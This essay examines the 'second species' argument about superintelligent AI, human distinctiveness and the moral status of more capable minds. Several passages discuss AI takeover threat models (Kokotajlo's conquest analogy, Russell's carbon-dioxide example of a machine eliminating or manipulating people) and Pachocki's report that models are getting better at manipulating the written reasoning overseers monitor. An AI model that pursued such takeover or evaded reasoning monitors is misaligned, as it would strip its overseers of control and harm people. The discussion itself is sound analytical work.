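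In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not predict which moves Garry Kasparov would make against a weaker player, since otherwise he would play as well as Kasparov, but that he could confidently predict Kasparov would win. By analogy, people can expect a superintelligence to defeat them without being able to describe how. The prediction is good when the players start with equal pieces. But if Kasparov had only a king, he would lose to anyone who knew how to give checkmate with a queen, and so would a perfect player. Ability can make up for a disadvantage in resources only up to a point, and nobody knows where that point is outside chess.

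A machine could also acquire resources without outwitting anyone if firms and governments delegate decisions to machines because they benefit from it, as accounts of gradual displacement suggest.

How much power the argument requires depends on its conclusion. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to bring complete world domination. The claim that the human future would depend on a machine's goals requires an advantage close to that. A machine could do terrible harm with far less, just as a virus can kill millions without controlling anything.

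### What the machines would aim at

If machines gained control and had exactly the same aims as people, people would lose power but might live very well. Whether such machines would have any right to rule is a separate question. The prediction of catastrophe assumes that machines' aims would differ from people's.

Disagreeing with Rodney Brooks, Russell argued that a machine can be very able and still indifferent to people. He asked Carroll why intelligence alone would lead it to favour people over Antarctic krill, which are far more numerous. Any connection between a machine's ability and human good, he said, "has to be designed in". The comparison is slightly unfair, because a machine trained on human writing has some reason to favour people over krill. But that reason comes from its training, not its intelligence, which is consistent with Russell's argument.

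Russell gives an example of how the design could fail. Suppose someone tells a machine to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level, and gives it no other objective. The simplest way is to get rid of the people who produce the carbon dioxide. If the instructions also forbid killing, the machine could spend decades persuading everyone through social media that it is immoral to have children, and humanity would die out. Someone could forbid that too, but he expects there would always be another route.

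The machine in this story takes its instructions more literally than present systems usually do. Pachocki says one common way of training AI to behave well can be very effective in the average case. But he worries about how machines will behave as they become more capable and meet situations less and less like their training.

### People make the first move

Gorillas and people descend from apes that had no say in how their descendants would evolve. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) contrasts this accident of evolution with AI, which people are building on purpose. Bostrom thinks this gives people their one advantage: "we get to make the first move". In *Human Compatible*, Russell compares the arrival of superintelligent AI to that of a superior alien civilisation, except that people have some say over AI. He doesn't think they have used that say well, and illustrates this with a joke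 email exchange in which aliens announce that they will land in 30 to 50 years and humanity sends back an out-of-office message.

The most important difference between people and gorillas is probably that people can choose what machines to build, because this affects nearly every step of the argument. People can decide not to build machines far more capable than themselves, or they can restrict what the machines have access to. They can also try to choose the machines' aims, though how much this helps depends on how precisely developers can do it.

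Developers cannot yet give AI good aims very precisely. Pachocki says that they grow AI more than they design it, by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. He describes two main ways of giving the resulting model good aims. One is to reward the model during training when its actions fit a written set of principles, but this tends to fail in situations that the training did not cover. The other is to build on the decent patterns of thought that the model has picked up from human writing, but further training on very hard objectives can teach it to distort that thinking to justify whatever achieves the objective.

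Because neither method is reliable, OpenAI also checks the results by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It tries not to reward or penalise this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to conceal anything there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable, because newer models can do much more without writing their reasoning out and are getting better at manipulating it. He believes no laboratory has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he wants governments and auditors to enforce shared safety standards.

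Yudkowsky and Soares start from a similar description of how developers make AI and reach a more extreme conclusion. They argue that because developers cannot choose what a superintelligence will want, it would end up wanting something that leaves no room for people, so governments should stop anyone from building one. Their argument holds only if almost every set of aims that training might produce would be fatal. Not knowing which aims training will produce is a good reason to fear a bad result, but a weaker reason to be nearly certain of one.

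Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, would use humans' advantage of moving first to keep the machines limited. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), he proposes very capable systems that always serve people and work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and he rejects the goal of an unbounded, highly autonomous entity. A system that surpassed every doctor at diagnosis and did nothing else would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The proposal would therefore largely avoid the gorilla problem if everyone followed it. But several companies and governments are able to move first, and the least cautious of them may build an unbounded system before the others can prevent it.

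### Ants, chickens, tigers and conquerors

Writers have used many other comparisons, which rest on different assumptions. In a 2015 online Q&A, Stephen Hawking said that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project would flood an anthill without any malice towards the ants. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in a 2025 interview that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you are not the most intelligent being should ask a chicken. Later that year he offered a more hopeful comparison, saying that the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI.

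The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) begins *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* by recalling that his pet rabbit once bit his finger by accident, and says he would be dead if it had been a tiger. He observes that people mostly keep pets that are weaker than they are, and that they have never had to apply this principle to intelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argued in a 2020 essay that the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro are precedents for an AI takeover, because small forces with limited advantages took control of large regions.

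| Comparison | What the writer wants to show | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Gorillas (Bostrom, Russell) | The less intelligent species lives on the other's terms | Intelligence is what gave people control, and machines would act on a similar scale |
| Ants (Hawking) | A powerful being can destroy others without malice | Its projects need what the others have, and it gives their interests almost no weight |
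| Chickens (Hinton) | Life can be very bad for beings that are not the most intelligent | Machines would treat people as people treat chickens |
| Mother and baby (Hinton) | A less intelligent being can influence a more intelligent one | Engineers can build lasting care into a machine |
| Pet rabbit and tiger (Smith) | A stronger companion is dangerous even when it means no harm | Superior intelligence is as hard to restrain as superior strength |
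| Colonial conquest (Kokotajlo) | A small force can take over a large society | Machines would want to, and could find allies or exploit divisions |
| Chess master (Yudkowsky) | One can predict who will win without predicting how | The sides have opposed aims and roughly equal resources |

The length of this list adds less support than it might seem to, because gorillas, ants and chickens are all examples of what one species, *Homo sapiens*, has done to others. If people are unusual in some way, such as in their drive to expand or their appetite for meat, all three comparisons depend on machines sharing that trait. The comparison with chickens is especially odd because people breed them by the billion for food, and a superintelligence would have no obvious use of that kind for human beings.

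The tiger example shows almost the opposite of what Smith needs. Zoos keep tigers quite safely because the keepers understand locks and the tigers do not. This supports the view that intelligence matters more than strength, but it also means a more intelligent companion would pose a different kind of danger, since it might understand the lock better than the keeper does.

The conquests are a useful comparison because both sides were human. The Spaniards were no cleverer than the Aztecs, but they had steel, horses and ships. Smallpox killed huge numbers of their opponents, and tens of thousands of local allies fought beside Cortés. The case gives some support both to the claim that a small force can win by exploiting divisions and to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that power comes from things other than intelligence.

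Hinton's comparison to a mother and baby is the only one in which the weaker party does well. But it is debatable whether the baby has any power. Its crying can bring its mother to it at night, but she decides where they live and what it eats, and she gives it medicine even when it resists. Babies also grow up and start to make their own decisions, while people might remain dependent on a superintelligence permanently. The comparison is a promising answer to the fear of catastrophe, if engineers can find out how to build an AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby, but it offers much less reassurance to anyone who wants people to keep running their own affairs.

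### Who benefits from the argument

Some critics distrust these comparisons because of who repeats them. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, objects to the claim by technology's "prophets" that godlike superintelligence is inevitable and only the people building it can keep humanity safe from it. He thinks the real political question is who decides what kinds of intelligence people build, and he wants the public to decide democratically. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho makes the related complaint that fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots have overshadowed AI's political and economic risks.

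Whether intelligence brings power doesn't depend on who profits from the belief. The belief could serve AI companies, because it makes their products sound enormously powerful and makes the companies look indispensable to anyone who is frightened. But Russell lists Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener among those who raised concerns about intelligent machines, and they did so long before there were AI companies of the present kind.

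Motives matter more when readers have to take a claim on trust. Pachocki says he expects rapid progress to continue "based on internal results", which outsiders cannot inspect, and his employer, OpenAI, benefits if investors believe him. His forecast therefore deserves less weight than a public test would. His motives give readers little reason to reject his account of why training methods fail, because other researchers can check it. His call for mandatory standards is also hard to explain by self-interest alone, since such standards would slow OpenAI down, although they might burden smaller competitors more.

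O'Sullivan's criticism also points to a gap in the comparison with gorillas. Companies own AI systems and decide what to use them for, whereas nobody owned the first humans or decided what they were for. Until AI systems escape that control, the power that comes with their greater intelligence would go to their owners. Pachocki acknowledges this danger when he warns of a world in which a few people with a large computer can do what once took thousands of experts. In such a world, most people could depend on those few as much as gorillas depend on humans.

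The second species argument is about what would follow if people built machines far more intelligent than themselves. It does not imply that superintelligence is inevitable. Someone could accept the whole argument and still agree with O'Sullivan that the public, not the companies, should decide whether anyone builds such machines.

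## What is left of human distinctiveness if machines are more intelligent

Even if people kept superintelligent machines under control, they would no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth. Many people find that prospect demeaning, and their reasoning usually comes to something like this:

1. Human beings are special because they are more intelligent than anything else on Earth.
2. Machines will become more intelligent than human beings.
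3. So human beings will no longer be special.

The argument that more intelligent machines would leave people no longer special works only if intelligence is the only thing that makes them special. If they are special for several reasons, they could lose one and keep the others. The argument also depends on what "special" means. People could be special by being the best at something, by being the only ones who have it, or by mattering a great deal. If machines were more intelligent, humans would no longer be the best thinkers, and they might no longer be the only ones who can prove theorems. It is much less clear that they would matter less or have reason to think less of themselves.

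### Turing's offer of consolation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing described a "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be "too dreadful", so people should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He said that few people put it so openly but that it affects most people who think about the subject at all. He wrote that people like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation, and would most like to show that they are *necessarily* superior, because then they could not lose their "commanding position".

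Turing expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectual people, because they value thinking more highly than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. If he was right, the people who write most about being surpassed by machines also mind it most, which is a reason to be a little careful when they describe the distress as universal.

Alan Turing considered the objection that thinking machines would be too dreadful to believe in, and thought it too flimsy to need refuting. "Consolation would be more appropriate", he wrote, suggesting the transmigration of souls as a source. This was presumably a joke. He had just argued that God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine, which would allow a person who minded being outranked by machines to be reborn as one.

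The three-step argument above assumes that machines are more intelligent and draws a conclusion about people. It doesn't infer that machines cannot think from how dreadful the consequences would be, so it needs an answer as well as consolation. Turing's word "necessarily" helps to explain the answers people give. A rival can always overtake someone who merely happens to be ahead, so people who want a secure position look for a quality that no machine could have.

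### Blows to human self-love

In a 1917 essay, summarised in a Mint column, Sigmund Freud described three blows that science had dealt to "the universal narcissism of men". Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that people share ancestors with apes. Freud claimed the third for himself, saying he had shown that the ego "is not master in its own house".

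Other writers have proposed a fourth. The historian Bruce Mazlish argued in 1967 that people would have to stop believing in a sharp break between themselves and machines. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), the philosopher Luciano Floridi gave the fourth place to Turing, because computers had ended the human monopoly on sophisticated information processing. In his treatise on AI, *Die vierte Kränkung* ("the fourth blow"), the German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski argues that machines made of dead matter will outdo people in many, if not all, intellectual fields, so intelligence can no longer be what makes people special.

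These proposals differ in how intelligent machines would have to be. Mazlish's blow would apply even if machines stayed rather stupid, because it concerns what kind of thing a person is. Safranski's concerns humanity's rank, so it depends on machines surpassing people in intelligence.

Safranski's blow also differs from Freud's three. Copernicus, Darwin and Freud changed what people believed about their location, their ancestry and their self-control, but left human abilities as they were. People could still be proud of belonging to a species intelligent enough to discover its own unimportance. A more intelligent machine would threaten that pride directly.

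Safranski is fairly cheerful about this. He argues that the first three blows did not lower humanity, as people feared at the time, and arguably raised it. Hardly anyone now feels humiliated that the Earth orbits the Sun. This is decent evidence that people get used to such news, but weaker evidence that they will get used to a blow to their abilities.

### Promethean shame and Hofstadter's distress

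According to Mint, Safranski's fourth blow is especially humiliating because people made the machines themselves. The philosopher Günther Anders had described a similar feeling in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (roughly, "the obsolescence of the human being", 1956). He called it "Promethean shame", after the Titan who gave fire to people in Greek myth. His main example is a visit to a technical exhibition in California in 1942, where a friend lowered his eyes in front of the machines and hid his hands behind his back. Anders thought his friend was ashamed that he owed his clumsy hands to the old-fashioned process of birth, when somebody had designed every part of the machines for a purpose.

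It is not obvious why makers should feel shame rather than pride. Engineers are usually pleased when a machine works well, and most parents are delighted when a child surpasses them. One explanation for the shame is that hardly anyone who visits an exhibition has built anything in it, so most visitors can say "we made this" only on behalf of the species.

Anders's friend also seems to have judged himself by a standard meant for products. A man is poor at drilling steel, but that is a failing only if drilling steel is his purpose. The shame is harder to dismiss when the machine does well at something people care about for its own sake, such as music.

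Computer-composed music troubled Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wanted Einstein placed far to the right on Yudkowsky's scale of minds. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he had guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, but Deep Blue proved him wrong. In the 1990s he heard music that a program by the composer David Cope had written in the style of Chopin, and found that trained musicians could mistake it for Chopin's own. His former student Melanie Mitchell describes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) how he later told a room of Google engineers he was terrified that minds as deep as Chopin's would turn out to be easy to imitate. In a 2023 podcast interview he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he felt diminished. He thought AI might soon be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches.

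Hofstadter seems to have feared both that machines will surpass people and that human depth is easy to produce. The second fear doesn't require a machine to be better than Chopin. It is that if a fairly simple program can write a convincing mazurka, there was less in Chopin's mazurkas than listeners had thought.

Cope's program is weak evidence for the second fear. It worked from Chopin's scores, so it showed that a program could imitate his style once he had invented it, not that inventing it was easy. Turing noticed a more general reason why achievements seem less impressive when machines match them. He wrote that when someone explains how a machine does something, people tend to think the method "really rather base", whatever it is, because it has to be mechanical. A full explanation of how Chopin's brain worked might well have the same effect, but it would not make the music any worse.

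### Replies that intelligence was never what mattered

Safranski rejects the first step of the argument. He thinks people were wrong to decide, after the earlier blows, that intelligence made them special. In his view, what makes them special is spirit (*Geist*), roughly an inner world in which someone suffers, hopes and fears. He calls people "living spirit" and AI "dead spirit" that recognises patterns people have created and plays them back. He sees a danger that people will mistake the imitation for the real thing, like Nathanael in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*, who falls in love with a woman called Olimpia and goes mad when she turns out to be a robot.

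The columnist in Mint objects that Safranski assumes AI can never become conscious. He finds this presumptuous because people barely understand what consciousness is, but he adds, without quite saying why, that the flaw is not fatal.

One reason is that Safranski needs only part of what he claims. If machines became conscious, people would no longer be the only highly intelligent beings with an inner life, but each person's inner life would be unchanged. A mother who learns that whales grieve for their calves has no reason to care less about her own children. Consciousness can therefore be a good reason to value human lives even if machines have it too. Only people who also want to be unique need a quality that no machine could have.

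*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, makes a related reply on religious grounds. It bases a person's worth on the dignity of being created in the image of God, not on skills or achievements. It also warns that treating human and artificial intelligence as equivalent encourages people to value one another for the work they can do. No test result could threaten this dignity, but people who do not believe humans were created in God's image will need another basis for human worth.

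The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling AI "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recounts asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023 how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She believes the word reduces human beings to task performance, obscures what people care about in being human, and encourages people to devalue human agency and autonomy.

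This complaint is fair to anyone who infers that a machine is "more than human" because it "outperforms humans". It applies less to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers only cognitive performance and leaves consciousness open. The word "superhuman" need not mislead anyone either, since nobody thinks a crane with superhuman strength is a higher form of life. Psychologists have so far found mixed evidence on whether talk of powerful AI makes people value human beings mainly for their performance.

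### Replies that machines are not really intelligent

Other people accept that intelligence is what makes humans special but deny that machines will have more of it. Benoît Monin, a professor of organisational behaviour at Stanford, noticed that people responded to each new advance in AI by saying that it was not real intelligence but "just mimicry and pattern matching" (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). Monin points out that people also learn by imitation and rely on shortcuts that often go wrong.

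People have a history of dropping measures of intelligence once machines meet them. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (March 2026), Klowden, who studies art, and Tao, a mathematician, recall that people considered chess a good measure of intelligence but largely abandoned it after engines beat the masters by "mindlessly" searching through possible moves. Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation, similarly lost its status as a gold standard once language models could effectively pass it. Klowden and Tao suggest that the ability to explain and defend the creative process behind a work could still serve as a marker "for now", but they also ask whether people would have to change the standard again if machines passed that test too.

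Abandoning a test of intelligence can be reasonable. People chose chess because everyone they knew who was good at it was also good at thinking about other things. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess well without that broader ability, so it no longer made sense to treat chess as proof of general intelligence. Abandoning tests becomes suspicious when someone rejects every test as soon as a machine passes it and never says what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent.

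Turing discussed something close to the suggestion about explaining and defending a work in 1950. He was replying to Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who had said that a machine would not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing imagined an examiner questioning the machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that "a spring day" would not scan. The examiner then asks about "a winter's day", and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine an "easy contrivance" if it kept answering like this.

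Someone could still insist that the machine feels nothing. Turing replied that by this standard nobody can be sure that other people think either, and that people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He admitted that consciousness is mysterious but didn't believe the mystery had to be solved before deciding whether machines think. This seems right about thinking in the sense of solving problems. People who say that a machine isn't *really* intelligent, however well it performs, often mean that it isn't conscious, and then they are defending Safranski's view rather than disputing the machine's intelligence.

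A more ambitious reply tries to prove that machines have a limit that people lack. Logicians showed in the 1930s that any digital computer, even one with unlimited memory, must fail on certain questions. For example, if a computer is asked whether a second machine will ever answer "yes" to anything, there are some second machines for which it will either answer wrongly or never answer. A person who sees why this happens may feel superior. Turing replied that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits, and that people give wrong answers too often to be very pleased about a machine's failure. He added that the person has outdone only that one machine, and that even if a person is cleverer than any given machine, other machines might be cleverer still.

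Believing that only humans have a certain ability can also affect how people judge evidence about whether machines have it. *Defending humankind* (2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 participants, who liked the same artwork less, saw it as less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as AI-made. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. People have good reasons to care how a work was made, such as whether it is a forgery, so this isn't necessarily prejudice. But if people who hold this belief see a picture as less creative because it is labeled as AI-made, their impression isn't evidence that machines lack creativity.

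### Three retreats and a Copernican view

Klowden and Tao also consider a more distant future in which AI matches or exceeds human experts in all practical respects. They describe three ways people might avoid the philosophical questions this would raise, and reject all three.

One response to more intelligent machines is to treat one's work as purely technical. A mathematician can adopt the formalist view that the only aim is to manipulate symbols according to precise rules, and a physicist can "shut up and calculate". An artist can work as an artisan, meeting a client's specification without judging the result. Then it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine does the work, as long as it meets the specification. Klowden and Tao object that technique is only part of what these people do, and that it offers little guidance on how to motivate the next generation of students or which questions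 to pursue out of curiosity.

Another fallback is to claim that human intellect or creativity has an ineffable special status that no imitation can share, however accurate. Klowden and Tao compare this to the "No True Scotsman" fallacy, in which a speaker dismisses every counterexample as not a genuine case. They observe that people also have uneven abilities and sometimes succeed through rote memory or random association, but that people judge machines much more harshly for doing the same. They suspect that those who hold this position are denying the uncomfortable truth that some prized human abilities are not much more sophisticated than the algorithms that mimic them. As AI improves, defenders of the position would have to rely on an ever shorter list of things that machines cannot yet do. They liken this to the "god of the gaps", the habit of finding evidence for God only in whatever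 science has not yet explained.

Supporters of the third retreat, surrender, hold that AI will soon supersede all human cognitive abilities, so there is little point in discussing what human contributions to mathematics, science or the arts are worth. Some of them regard thinking as a chore that people should automate as quickly as possible to have more leisure. Klowden and Tao warn that human abilities could then decay until nobody can monitor, control or even understand the machines running civilisation.

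Klowden and Tao call these positions "straw-man" extremes and think there is room between them. People still play chess, for instance, and none of the three retreats describes how they now think about the game. Klowden and Tao suggest a cognitive version of the Copernican revolution. Astronomers came to see the Earth as one planet among countless others instead of the centre of the universe, but people went on caring about it more than about other planets, without contradiction. In the same way, people could stop treating human intelligence as the centre of the cognitive universe and accept that it belongs to the same category as artificial intelligence, though with many differences, while remaining attached mainly to their own. They might also gain an outside view of human thought, which was hard to get when there was nothing to compare it with.

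According to this reply, humans are not central or unique, but little depends on that. Its best point is about attachment. A father can love his daughter more than other children without believing that she is the best child in the world, and he would not have to love her less if he met a cleverer child.

But the comparison with planets leaves out that one intelligence can be better than another. Copernicus did not show that another planet was better than the Earth, and no other known planet is a better home for people. Klowden and Tao describe intelligences "comparable in many ways to our own" and ways in which they complement each other. A superintelligence, though, would be better than people at nearly everything, so people might have little to add. Attachment would survive that because it never depended on a comparison, but pride in being good at thinking is more vulnerable.

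### Choosing a new trait after each defeat

The charge of relying on an ever shorter list applies to anyone who names a new quality as the truly human one each time a machine acquires the previous one. Such a change would be easier to respect if people had cared about the new quality before they needed it to set humans apart, and if they could say in advance what it would take for a machine to have it.

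Old lists help somewhat with the first condition. In 1950 Turing collected things that people said no machine would ever do. Few people would now include two of them, using words properly and learning from experience. Others were having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong and falling in love. More than seventy years later, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin included humour, morality and love among ten qualities they classed as distinctively human. The list has become shorter, as Klowden and Tao would expect, but people named the remaining qualities long before language models existed, so they did not choose them to exclude those models.

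It can also be reasonable to name different qualities depending on what humans are being compared with. Someone describing a whale would mention its lungs to a person who knows only fish, and its fins to a person who knows only cows. Monin says that when people compared themselves with animals, they pointed to language, reason and logic. Now that they compare themselves with machines, they point to feelings, many of which they share with animals. Together, these answers suggest that human beings are distinctive for a combination of qualities rather than any single one.

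Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, shows how difficult it is to base human distinctiveness on a single quality. He grants that AI may surpass people on almost every measure, perhaps by as much as people surpass mice, but argues that everyone has overlooked the real difference, which is the central nervous system. It lets people feel pain, joy and love, he says, so only they can fully understand what their actions do to others and develop a sound ethics. In his view, nobody can manufacture or simulate a nervous system, because it has to grow.

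Stewart does well on the first condition, because caring about feeling is nothing new and he gives reasons for it. But mice also have central nervous systems, which by his own account evolved more than 500 million years ago. People differ from mice largely in intelligence and language, and he expects machines to surpass people in both. His example of the psychopath shows that a nervous system is not enough for ethics either. His claim that nobody could ever build a nervous system also needs more support. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence would allow a machine made from cultured brain tissue, which does grow.

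Stewart does worse on the second condition. He says that convincing displays of empathy would not count as evidence, because a machine could simulate them, but he doesn't say what would. Others face the same difficulty, because there is no agreed test for consciousness that machines could clearly pass or fail. This is partly why people who base human distinctiveness on feeling are unlikely to suffer a defeat like the one at chess.

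### Experiments on what people call essential

Santoro and Monin investigated whether news about AI changes what people regard as essential to being human. They began after noticing how defensive people were about AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. According to Simmons, the researchers listed twenty human attributes. They thought people share ten of these with AI, including logic, language, memory and recognising faces, and that the other ten, including beliefs, desires, personality and relationships, are distinctively human. Two hundred people then rated how capable humans and AI were of each. Participants rated humans higher on all twenty, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

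In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article, half about "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half about the remarkable features of trees. They then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Further experiments brought the total to 5,111 participants, and in one of them, simply mentioning that AI was advancing had the same effect.

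The researchers had also expected readers to downgrade the attributes that people share with AI, but people who had just read about clever machines considered logic, for example, no less central to human nature. They put more weight on other attributes without putting less on the shared ones.

The result doesn't show that the participants felt threatened, because reading about AI draws attention to the ways people differ from machines, and the distinctive attributes are exactly those. An article about trees would not single them out, since trees lack nearly everything on both lists. The participants may have been describing people by contrast with machines. They also answered shortly after reading, and Santoro and Monin point out that they collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar. They wonder whether people will eventually get used to advances in AI or keep finding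 new distinctions.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reports three experiments with 920 participants on "agency", which in psychology usually means the capacity to plan and act. People who saw robots as having more agency then rated agency as *less* important to being human. Santoro and Monin had looked for this kind of downgrading and did not find it, although agency was not on their list.

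In the second of these experiments, the difference was 0.42 points on the rating scale. The researchers estimated how much of it arose because participants felt that robots threatened human distinctiveness. Participants in the high-agency condition scored 1.01 points higher on this feeling of threat, and each extra point was associated with a 0.08-point drop in the importance of agency. Multiplying the two gives about 0.08 points, so the feeling of threat explains only about a fifth of the difference.

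*Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) compares people's views before and after exposure to language models. Afterwards, participants considered the attributes of a mind less unique to humans but rated their own minds more highly. The higher self-ratings suggest that exposure to intelligent machines does not simply humble people.

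These results bear on Vallor's worry that talk of superhuman AI reduces people to their performance. Santoro and Monin's readers did nearly the opposite by putting more weight on morality, personality and relationships. The robot experiments give her some support, since participants attached less importance to human agency when robots seemed to have more of it. All the effects were in questionnaire ratings, and none of the experiments involved a machine that was better than people at everything.

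### Living among cleverer people

Most people, like the ordinary chess player, already know that many others are better than they are, and still think quite well of themselves. It is hard to see why a more intelligent machine should change that.

One answer is that she took some of her pride in humanity rather than in herself. People say "we" landed on the Moon, although very few of them were involved. According to social identity theory, which Simmons describes as the starting point for Santoro and Monin's work, people identify with a group and define themselves partly by contrast with outsiders. A cleverer neighbour belongs to her group, so his success can add to her pride, but a machine that succeeds is a rival. This would explain why humanity's loss of rank could hurt someone whose own rank had hardly changed.

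But the boundary of the group is not fixed. Safranski finds the machines humiliating because people made them, and someone else could count them among human achievements for the same reason. Whether a person feels humiliation or pride probably depends on who owns the machines and whether she has any share in what they do. Someone who is losing her job to them, for example, will find it difficult to take pride in them as "our" invention.

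The range of a machine's abilities also matters. A person who is worse at mathematics than her brother can usually find something she does better, such as telling stories or judging character, and much of ordinary self-respect seems to depend on this. If a machine were better than her at every kind of thinking she cared about, she would have no such strength to find. No human rival has ever had so complete an advantage, since even the greatest mathematicians were bad at something.

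People have believed before that they ranked below a higher intelligence. For many centuries most Christians, Jews and Muslims believed in angels whose understanding far exceeded their own, and in a God who knew everything. They did not conclude that human life was worthless or that thinking was a waste of time. So people can accept a much lower rank and still keep a high opinion of human beings. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because these believers also thought that God had made them for a purpose and cared what became of them, and a superintelligence might do neither.

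## Whether greater ability gives greater moral status or a right to rule

A person may still think well of herself after machines surpass her, but her worth also includes what others owe her, which doesn't depend on her opinion. If a superintelligence mattered more morally than she did, sacrificing her for its benefit might be right. If it knew better than any parliament what should happen, it might be entitled to decide how she lived.

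### What moral status rests on

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Unlike smashing a neighbour's tractor, beating the neighbour's horse wrongs the animal as well as its owner. Philosophers have mainly traced moral status to sentience, to rational agency or to membership of a kind.

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. It may come in degrees, since a person can probably suffer in more ways than a prawn can. But it has no obvious connection with the ability to solve problems. A toothache does not hurt more because the person who has it is clever. If moral status depends on sentience, a superintelligence that felt nothing would have none.

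Rational agency is the ability to act for reasons and to answer to others for what one does. A machine might have it without feeling anything. People have it in different degrees, and newborns don't have it at all, though almost everyone thinks they matter.

Membership of the human species, as a basis for moral status, covers babies and doesn't come in degrees. But McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, points out that many people accept the use of human embryos, so they cannot believe that being human is enough. He also finds it odd that anyone would need a biologist to learn a being's moral status. Species membership would also be a poor protection against a superior machine, because the machine's defenders could say it belonged to a higher kind.

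### Equal inside the circle

Of these grounds, rational agency is the most favourable to a cleverer machine. It also raises a problem for equality among people, as Kirby (2024) explains in *The Problem of Basic Equality*. If some rationality gives a person worth, more rationality should apparently give more worth, and people differ in rationality, empathy and almost every other quality that might matter. The philosopher Richard Arneson calls this the "pressure of reason".

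John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) offers a way to resist the idea that greater ability gives greater moral status. It relies on what Rawls called a range property. Being inside a circle is one example, because points at different distances from the centre are all equally inside. Rawls thought people were equals in a similar way, because nearly everyone has enough of two capacities: to form a view of what is worth pursuing in life, and to understand and act on principles of justice. On this view, a superintelligence with both capacities would have the same moral status as people, however much greater its abilities were.

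Anyone who defends Rawls's threshold has to explain why differences above it should be ignored. Andersson reports in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality* that critics have dismissed the threshold as ad hoc. An examiner who gives the same pass to everyone above 50% still needs a reason to disregard the difference between 51% and 99%.

Sometimes there is a good reason to ignore differences in ability above a threshold. A racing driver has no more right of way than any other licensed driver, because a driving licence exists to admit safe drivers to the road, not to reward skill. Andersson defends Rawls in roughly this way. Rawls was writing only about distributive justice, the fair terms on which people who cooperate share the results. To take part, a person has to understand and keep agreed rules, and someone who is exceptionally good at this is no more a participant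 than anyone else. Andersson adds that differences in capacity above the threshold depend on luck, which is a poor basis for higher status.

This seems a good answer to the objection that the threshold is arbitrary, but it applies only to shares in a joint enterprise and leaves open whether it is wrong to kill someone who takes no part. A superintelligence might also produce everything by itself. People could still keep agreements with it, but it is debatable whether that would make them partners or only recipients.

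Kirby also considers the property of having a capacity to any degree, which needs no threshold, just as having some length needs no cut-off but being more than ten metres long does. On this view, any animal with a trace of reason would be people's equal. Kirby concludes that defenders of both approaches have shifted the pressure of reason without removing it.

### Whether anything could rank above persons

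Someone could draw a smaller circle inside Rawls's that contains only superintelligent beings. Philosophers have debated this mostly in relation to enhanced humans, but the arguments also apply to machines if machines have moral status at all.

Allen Buchanan defended a single threshold in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person is a being that can reason about what to do and take part in practices of mutual accountability.
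2. Everyone who can do this has the same moral status, however well they do it.
3. So improving these capacities would produce an enhanced person and not a being of higher status.

Buchanan observes that people already differ greatly in these capacities and that this doesn't tempt anyone to give up equality. But this supports equality only within the human range. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so*, calls a threshold "weak" if moderate improvements beyond it make no difference but very large ones might. For example, a language school puts students with rather different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class but also has an advanced class. The equality of all existing people fits a weak threshold as well as a strong one. Buchanan makes a stronger argument when he challenges his opponents to say what the higher threshold would consist of.

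McMahan begins from the claim that nobody is strictly inviolable. Most people think it is permissible to kill one innocent person if that is the only way to prevent the murder of enough others (say, 1,000). He then imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, and who also live longer and are capable of greater well-being. He finds it plausible that one could kill a person to save only 900 supra-persons, but that killing a supra-person might be permissible only if it saved 1,100 people, or even 2,000.

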